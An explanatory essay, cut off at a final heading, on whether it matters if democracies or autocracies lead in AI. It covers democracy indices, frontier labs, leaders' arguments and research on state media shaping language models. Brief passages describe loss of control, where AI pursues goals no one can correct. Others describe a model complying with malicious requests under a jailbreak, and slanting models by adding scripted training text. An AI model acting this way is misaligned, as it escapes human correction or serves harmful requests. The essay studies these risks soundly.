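# Democratic and Authoritarian Leadership in AI: Whether a State's Values Change the Outcome

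## What the question means

If very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) arrives, does it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy builds it first? Many officials, company leaders and researchers believe it does, because they expect the leading state's political values to shape how people use the technology. Critics reply that an obedient AI will carry out the orders of whoever controls it, and that such power could end democracy in the country that holds it. Some add that a race to be first makes it more likely that no government will control the AI at all.

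*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by someone who is a citizen of neither the United States nor China, states the disagreement in its simplest form. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The author assumes for the sake of argument that an AGI would follow the national interest of the country that built it, then asks whether anyone has written down a reason for a foreigner to prefer the American one. The author adds that China's governing class seems more intelligent than America's.

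Several of the replies were about a country's politics rather than the AI's own values. One commenter thought that the world is less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions where the state censors the press, and that American voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits would get in the way of anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Another preferred China because its government would share the new wealth more evenly, which in their view mattered far more than free speech. Someone answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters get a chance to change course every four years. One commenter wrote that intelligent rulers are good news only if they care about you. These are forum comments, not research, but they show people reaching the same verdict for quite different reasons.

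"First" may also mean a lead of only a few months. The commenter who raised secrecy doubted that anyone really chooses between AGI in America and AGI in China, and saw the realistic choice as between China getting there six to twelve months after the United States and getting there three to six months after. Sam Roggeveen similarly objects, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, that a race implies a finish line and a winner. He draws on the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", an edge large enough for world domination, since Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely. Roggeveen compares AI to the atomic bomb, arguing that it mattered enormously who built the bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming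 second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War.

The question still applies even if the AI race has no finish line, because a state could gain influence by staying somewhat ahead for a long time or by supplying the models that everyone else runs. A lead here means an advantage in AI that one state or coalition has over its rivals. It may be in model capability, computing power, adoption (how widely people and firms use AI) or exports, and a state can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

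### Democracies and autocracies

A liberal democracy is a state with competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and legal limits on what the government may do to its citizens. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is one whose rulers face few independent legal limits and cannot lose power through competitive elections. Most countries fall somewhere between the two.

The best-known attempt to measure the scale is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its researchers ask experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to score matters such as government censorship and the impartiality of the state administration. They then combine the scores into several indices. The relevant one here, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and has an electoral part (free and fair elections, universal suffrage, freedom of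 speech and association) and a liberal part (whether the legislature and the courts restrain the executive, and whether the law protects everyone's civil liberties equally). For 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives Denmark 0.88, France 0.80, South Korea 0.74, the United States 0.57, the United Arab Emirates 0.08 and China 0.04.

They also sort countries into four types. Closed autocracies, such as China, hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but without enough freedom for the vote to be fair. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have effective checks on the executive and protect civil liberties. At the end of 2025 there were 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies. The boundaries are debatable, and V-Dem's steering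 committee endorses the main indices but not this typology. Still, the boundaries matter in practice. India, with a score of 0.26, counts as an electoral autocracy, so a "coalition of democracies" that included India would not consist only of democracies by this standard.

Countries' scores also change. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, mostly because the experts saw weaker restraints on the president and less freedom for the media. V-Dem puts the uncertainty range for the 2025 figure at 0.51 to 0.62. On the fourfold scheme the country is now an electoral democracy, marked as possibly still belonging in the liberal group. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which scores political rights out of 40 and civil liberties out of 60, is less severe. It gives the United States 81 points and still rates it "Free", while China gets 9 points. But 81 is the lowest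 American score since the organisation began publishing such figures in 2002, and Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) attributes a loss of 12 points over two decades to administrations of both parties.

Countries' scores on the liberal index rarely change suddenly. Nord and colleagues found no statistically significant change in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. But the United States, the country most people have in mind when they say that democracies should lead in AI, had the largest fall that year. V-Dem estimates that it was about three times the size of the next largest.

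### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In late 2026, American companies build these models, with Chinese companies behind them. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve points below the leading model at the time.

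Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as a contest among three companies, while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery company. Other countries contribute little at this level. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2026), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list of models is hand-picked rather than complete, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both.

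Companies built more than nine in ten of those models. So "a democracy" building powerful AI first is shorthand for a private firm building it under a democracy's laws, and the government may or may not be able to direct that firm. Segal goes further in *The AI Balance of Power*, describing a contest between two states in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power.

### How a model is made

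The models in question are mostly language models, which developers build in stages. Political leanings can enter at any stage.

The first is training on text. The developer splits a large body of writing into tokens (words and pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days. The model can pick up a political slant at this stage without anyone deliberately giving it one. If nearly all the text about an event comes from one government's newspapers, the most probable continuation of a sentence about that event will resemble those newspapers.

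After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then shapes its behavior in post-training. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers, and people or other AI models compare rival answers and mark the better one. The developer adjusts the parameters again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse some questions and requests. The same technique can teach a model to refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent or to refuse to answer questions about a head of state.

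Filters come last. They are programs separate from the model that screen a user's question before the model receives it, or an answer before the user sees it, and they do not change the model's parameters. A company can therefore offer the same model in two countries with filters that block different subjects in each.

How the developer releases the model determines how much of this an outsider can undo. Many developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet; 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released this way. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, but the weights retain whatever training and post-training put into them until the new owner trains the model further. American frontier laboratories mostly keep their models closed,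 while Gul notes that China is a major force in open weights.

### Four meanings of "value alignment"

When someone says that a country's AI does or does not share democratic values, they may be talking about the values expressed in the model's output, how obedient it is, how the state uses it, or the rules the state spreads abroad. People often shift between these meanings.

Output values are the political and moral leanings visible in what a model says, omits or refuses. Researchers can measure them fairly directly by asking models from different countries the same questions and comparing the answers.

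Obedience is the degree to which an AI system does what whoever controls it wants, whatever that is. A perfectly obedient system would help a court clerk and a secret policeman equally well. Output values and obedience conflict in one respect, since a model that refuses certain orders on principle is less obedient.

How a state uses AI includes what its ministries, armies and police forces do with it, and whether courts, legislatures and journalists can stop them. Researchers can learn a good deal about this from budgets, laws and court cases, without testing a model. The rules a state spreads abroad include technical standards, export conditions, and laws that other governments copy. These rules concern what happens in third countries, which the leading state's own citizens may have little reason to follow.

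A state's values can change how facial recognition is used without changing the software itself. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from known faces, and reports a match when two lists are close enough. Its output expresses no opinions, so there are no values in it to assess. The operator fully controls which faces it searches for, whether those of missing children or of everyone who attended a banned demonstration. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) describes a government that persecutes its critics and still holds several hundred thousand Uyghurs unjustly in prison. Under such a government, a tool for finding people would serve repression however neutral its design. If a foreign city bought the same software and its courts required a warrant for each search, the same product would be used differently. The exporting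 state would have spread its rules only if the sale came with something else, such as a technical standard or a model law on police access.

The reverse is also true. Wang, in the letter that Roggeveen quotes, mentions that some American technology companies use Chinese open-weight models. A company that uses one to write software takes on the model's output values, including any omissions that Chinese content rules required of the developer. But the company controls the copy on its servers, and the Chinese government has no say in how the company uses it.

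Evidence about one of the four is thus weak evidence about the others. If a test finds that a Chinese chatbot repeats its government's position on Taiwan, we learn something about censorship and about what the chatbot's users will read. But we learn little about what the Chinese state would do with an AI able to plan military operations, and nothing about whether an American president would use one with more restraint. The case for democratic leadership rests mainly on uses of AI and on rules abroad, which are harder to measure than a chatbot's answers.

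### Technical alignment

All four meanings assume that somebody can steer the AI. Technical alignment is the engineering problem of getting a system to do what a human intends, whether that human is a Danish minister or a Chinese general. If engineers fail badly enough at this, the result is loss of control, in which advanced AI systems pursue goals that no human or state can correct. The builder's form of government then no longer makes much difference.

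One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that it is premature to ask what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence before asking whether their country's laboratories are likely to produce one. The commenter thought American laboratories fell well short in this respect and Chinese ones fell further short, and listed things that seemed to have no Chinese counterpart, such as government safety institutes and researchers who resign in protest. Another participant replied with a 2024 report by the organisation Concordia AI, which documents a Chinese discussion of AI safety that sometimes extends to the risk of human extinction, though it is far less prominent than the American one. A country's politics might therefore affect technical alignment indirectly, through how freely its researchers can raise an alarm, but this doesn't mean that its AI would have better values.

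Technical alignment means that an AI does what its designers intended, which is different from obeying whoever gives it orders. The two are easy to confuse because both involve doing what someone wants. If designers succeed in building an AI that refuses unlawful orders from their own government, the AI is technically aligned even when it disobeys an official who gives such an order.

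## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

People who want democracies to lead in AI rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but most of them rely on some or all of five premises:

1. A lead in AI gives a state great power over other states, and that power may last.
2. The leader's political system shapes how people build and use AI.
3. The leader's rules and values spread to other countries.
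4. A democracy in the lead will restrain itself and remain a democracy.
5. The gain from leading outweighs the dangers of competing for the lead.

If all five are true, democracies should try to gain and keep a lead in AI. A lead that brought no great power would matter no more than a lead in car exports. If political systems made no difference to how states use AI, a foreigner would have no reason to prefer one leading state to another. If the leading democracy stopped being one, an autocrat would gain the lead without catching up. Someone who accepts everything else can still think the competition is too dangerous.

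### How much power a lead would give

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive in war. He expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years, and he compares the resulting gap to the one in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of even a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He also thinks nuclear weapons would probably not save the weaker side, because better sensors and swarms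 of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and launchers first.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons in much the same way. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom could work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that the leader might also stay ahead, because each generation of AI helps to design the next and the gap can therefore widen by itself. Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about nuclear deterrence. He thinks it might still work but would not want to rely on it.

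Both men argue by analogy. The Gulf War shows what a gap of 20 to 30 years in weapons can do. Whether a short lead in AI would open such a gap depends on how quickly a state can turn ideas into working weapons, and Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how much delay to expect.

### Why the political system should matter

To repress a country, an autocrat needs people to read messages, follow suspects and shoot at crowds, and those people sometimes refuse, warn the victims or change sides. Amodei argues that powerful AI would free autocrats from this dependence, and his company, Anthropic, repeats the claim in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026). Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers and police that obeyed one leader perfectly would end coups and popular uprisings. A dictatorship with superintelligence might be permanent, which no past dictatorship has been. This would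 be a case of lock-in, in which rulers or values become secure enough to last indefinitely.

*The Adolescence of Technology* describes the tools that worry Amodei most. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. A personal AI could use what it had learned about someone over years to talk them into almost any ideology. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on how to use these tools.

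The claim about enforcers concerns obedience, so whether the drones would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd matters far more than whether their software would praise democracy when asked. The claim applies to any government that owns such drones, but proponents prefer democracies because democratic leaders still have to face courts, legislatures and voters.

Aschenbrenner has another reason, which doesn't depend on Western values being the best. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in systems that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to keep themselves in power. He said that if they took the lead, they could also force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over user data, and could develop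 new cyberweapons (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*).

### The entente strategy and other ways to spread the rules

The best-known plan for turning a lead into influence is the entente strategy, which Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He took the name from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick", in Amodei's terms) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to every country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme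 that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off taking the deal than continuing to compete.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and thinks it may help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that democracies that lead in AI could offer people in autocracies sources of information that their governments technically can't block. He mentions Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how dissidents can break a dictator's hold on people, and imagines everyone carrying an AI that could give similar advice.

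By June 2026 Amodei had changed the terms of membership somewhat. He still wants a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, but members would now have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. These conditions are easier to meet than a requirement to support a campaign for democracy. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, each keeping full authority over its own affairs. India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, could in principle join on these terms.

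Aschenbrenner would ask even less of China's political system. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would promise China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. This version hardly needs democratic values to spread. But it would leave the Chinese government in power, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how the deal would stop it from using advanced AI to make its rule permanent, the outcome he fears.

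Altman also called for an American-led coalition, and told Axios (2024) that he did not see Washington taking the matter as seriously as it deserved. He proposed tighter security for the coalition's AI, many more data centres and power plants, common rules on exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set norms. One of his models was ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

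The US government relies more on sales. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and aims to get other countries to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards. The reason given on the government's *AI Action Plan* website is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. The plan's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for leading open models "founded on American values", in the hope that they become standard in business and research worldwide. It also directs federal agencies to promote international rules that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, in a passage quoted in R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

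The title of Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) sums up how the plan differs from the entente strategy. Chatham House also notes that Chinese open-weight models appeal to countries that want more control over vital technology than a contract with an American provider would give them. Much of the American government's case is about the national interest. President Trump's preamble to the plan, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official could make the same argument for China, so it gives people elsewhere no reason to prefer an American lead.

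### The case for competing despite the dangers

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think that a comfortable lead would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous period of development for fear of China, while a two-year lead would let it stop for, say, six months to make sure that it could control its systems. Amodei similarly wants to hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips, so that democracies have time to build AI more carefully. Common laws and industry standards would then govern competition between companies within democracies.

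Aschenbrenner thinks no treaty would be stable, because either side could secretly break it and gain a decisive advantage. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade autocracies to stop developing AI, or enforce a promise to do so. But he accepts that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead, and a lead only helps with safety if the leader does slow down. Altman wrote that there was "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole approach of seeking a democratic lead as fundamentally flawed.

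### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's 2028 paper, published on May 14, 2026, makes the argument in more detail and sets a target and a deadline. It starts with computing power, citing an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic estimates that American models are only "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but have kept up by getting round American restrictions.

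Chinese laboratories can obtain restricted chips by smuggling them into China or by using them remotely in foreign data centres, since American export law does not cover remote use. They can also use distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a better one. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies to collect answers from the companies' models on a large scale. Anthropic argues that stopping both distillation and access to restricted chips could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028.

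In the good scenario, American policymakers do this. American companies make all the best models, much of the world economy runs on them, and China doesn't reach the United States' 2028 capabilities until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies, who strengthen it further by enlarging the market for American AI and helping to set global rules. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

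In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, although the introduction mentions China overtaking America. That gap is about the same as the one Anthropic described in May 2026. China gains its advantage by putting its slightly weaker models to use faster, in its economy and its armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap, good-enough AI around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

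Anthropic therefore divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who makes best use of AI in companies and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable while AI transforms the economy.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but thinks China could make up for weaker models through adoption and distribution. It says little about resilience. Like Roggeveen, it objects to the word "race", which implies a finish line.

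Anthropic also argues that AI will be less safe if Chinese models are close behind, because American firms will feel pressure to release products with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts but believes they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

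A lead of 12 to 24 months would delay automated repression in China but not prevent it. If the Chinese government gets the necessary AI in 2030 instead of 2028, its citizens gain two years. Anthropic calls the interval "breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, so any lasting benefit to people in China depends on whether those rules spread there and still bind the government after it has caught up.

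The paper contains much less about whether the leading democracy will restrain itself. Anthropic writes that responsibility for AI should rest with elected governments, and expects the good scenario to produce AI that protects civil liberties. But none of its three recommendations, which are to tighten controls on chips, stop distillation and promote American exports, limits what a democratic government may do with AI.

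### Limits on democracies and companies

Amodei's own essays do propose such limits. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or keep power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He puts democracies second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own population. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

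His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like autocracies. That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks existing law may not be enough to prevent these. He says it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could listen to them all, but an AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

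Amodei is less strict about autonomous weapons, which democracies may need against an invader, but he worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation, and that the government not use them inside the United States. Amodei would also stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk for surveillance and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

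Amodei wants laws to make sure that a democracy in the lead behaves well, but most of these laws do not yet exist. If legislatures never pass them, his argument for a democratic lead is weaker, but he doesn't say that democracies should then stop competing. He supports arming them with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. Aschenbrenner is also uneasy, because he expects anyone who controls superintelligence to find it hard not to use it to crush opposition. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold.

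Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to list AI companies as a danger. These companies control data centres and the best models, know better than anyone how to use them, and may have daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whose opinions they could try to manipulate. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. In June 2026 he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and that each needed checks.

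### Strong and modest versions

The strong form of the argument is that democracies should gain a decisive advantage in AI and keep it permanently. The modest form is only that they should not fall behind an autocracy. The modest form depends on much less, because its supporters have to show that being far behind is dangerous but not that being ahead would let a country remake the world. Someone who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely whatever happens, as Dan Wang does, can accept the modest form and still reject the strong one.

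Proponents often move between the two forms. Amodei wrote in 2024 that even a temporary advantage would be enough, then hoped that democracies could turn it into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Anthropic's target, a lead of 12 to 24 months, is between the two. Such a lead is not permanent, but Anthropic is asking for much more than not falling behind, because it regards staying only a few months ahead as failure.

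The table shows how each version treats the five premises.

| Version | A lead gives lasting power | Political system matters | Rules and values spread | Democracy restrains itself | Worth the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Argued, in the strongest form | Argued | Hardly needed | Hoped for | Argued |
| Altman, 2024 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Assumed | Asserted |
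| Entente strategy, 2024 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Assumed | Assumed |
| US government, 2025 | Asserted | Asserted, for American values | Asserted, through exports | Assumed | Assumed |
| Anthropic's scenarios, May 2026 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Assumed | Argued |
| Amodei's essays, 2026 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Proposed as law | Argued |

### Commercial interests

Most of these people would gain if governments took their advice. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back their Chinese competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would bring them customers. The Decoder's report on *The Adolescence of Technology* noted that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration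 authorities track migrants. OpenAI needs the data centres and power plants that Altman calls for, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone in his article that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Whether AI would let dictators stop relying on human enforcers does not depend on whether the person saying so has a financial stake in AI. The argument's proponents also sometimes take positions that go against their interests. Amodei wants compulsory outside testing of frontier models and would let the government block their release, which could cost Anthropic money. A suspicious reader could answer that large companies cope with such rules better than small ones, but that is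 also a guess about motives and doesn't show that the premises are false.

A company's interests matter more when outsiders have to trust what it says. One example is Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories keep up largely by copying American models, since the companies asking for protection also hold the account records. Anthropic does cite Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. The estimate that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is harder to check because it is a forecast, and the company that made it would benefit from the policy.

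## How a state's values get into an AI system

A state's values can enter a model through five routes: the text available for developers to collect, laws on which text they may use, post-training, filters on the finished service, and official approval before release. The last four depend on a government's power over the companies that build AI or offer it on its territory, but the available text can also affect models that foreign companies build. Democracies can use some of these routes. The US government, for instance, sets conditions on the models it buys. China uses all five, and its published rules are detailed enough to follow step by step.

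### State media in the training data

Developers train language models on text that is easy to collect, and governments with large media operations publish a great deal of it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) reports six studies of how this affects commercial chatbots. Five examine state-coordinated media in China, meaning news text that the government has scripted or selected for publication. The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, many of them in commercial papers, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

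The first study searched for this material in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third text. Just over 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The ratio falls to 12 to one in a fairer comparison that also counts Wikipedia text copied onto other sites.

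The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Among documents about football and the weather, it stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all those sites would still have collected most of the material.

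OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. Each did at least as well on these as on phrases typical of other Chinese web pages, although the state phrases were harder to guess. The models had very probably been trained on the text, but the test didn't measure whether this had changed the opinions they express.

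### The added-training experiment

The third study tested that directly. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. They used scripted news for one copy, government-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics from the same years for another, and ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX for a third. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

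GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with the original model's. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

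The experiment's most informative comparison is between scripted articles and other Chinese news about similar events. Chinese writers might praise their country more than English-language writers do even without official instructions, in which case training a model on more Chinese text would make it more favourable to China anyway. But the scripted articles had a larger effect than the other news, so the scripting itself seems to matter.

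The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share tokens with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and there was some in English.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and models tend to be influenced more by text they see late in training. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they stress that they don't know how closely either version resembles commercial training. They present it as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

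### The same question in two languages

Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT without the state's articles, but they can test for the articles' influence by asking the same question in Chinese and in English. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when prompted in Chinese, so if state media has influenced it, its answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

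For the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language the prompt had been in. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

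The researchers then used AI models as judges to test more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

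The fifth study used questions from real people instead of the researchers' own. It took 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Half of the political requests in a WildChat sample were for help with writing such as school essays and work documents, so some of the slant may end up in text that other people read without knowing a chatbot wrote it.

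A difference between answers in two languages doesn't show which answer is more accurate. English-language text has its own slants, and the studies use English as a point of comparison, not as a neutral standard.

### The comparison of 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries, from Norway to Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The country's own media therefore probably supplied much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

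Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, they tended to differ little between languages or to be slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It was specific to questions about the country itself, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything in, say, Turkmen.

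This is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their six studies have other possible explanations, some more innocent, but argue that state influence best explains all the results together. They also expect that they missed most of the state's indirect effects on what people write, including what censorship keeps people from publishing. Nobody has a commercial model trained without state-influenced text to compare with existing models.

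The models in the main studies date from 2023 to early 2025. On their project website, Waight and colleagues have since replicated the memorisation, two-language and 37-country results with the newest models available when the paper came out. Companies could remove the difference between languages, for instance by automatically translating every question into English, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the symptom and leave the state's text in the training data.

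### Influence over models built abroad

These results mean that an autocracy can influence models built in a democracy without regulating them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are more favourable to Xi in Chinese because they were trained on the Chinese-language web, where the state has published its own views and removed many critical ones.

Waight and colleagues think governments have so far had this influence by accident but now have a reason to seek it deliberately. Autocracies may have an advantage because state-owned outlets don't depend on subscriptions and often leave their articles free to read. Independent newspapers in democracies put up paywalls, and the *New York Times* is suing to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. A chatbot also presents what it has learned without naming the source, so users may mistake a government's claim for a neutral fact.

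A democratic lead in model capability would not solve this problem, because the leading companies would still be training on the same web. But the evidence is about the values models express in their answers, mostly answers about a government in that government's own language. It doesn't show that Beijing could get an American model to obey it.

Control over the developer may have a larger effect. When the team compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 75.3% above, because it comes from comparing two models instead of two languages. It also reflects every difference between the two companies, including the rules Chinese developers must follow.

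### Legal duties on training data

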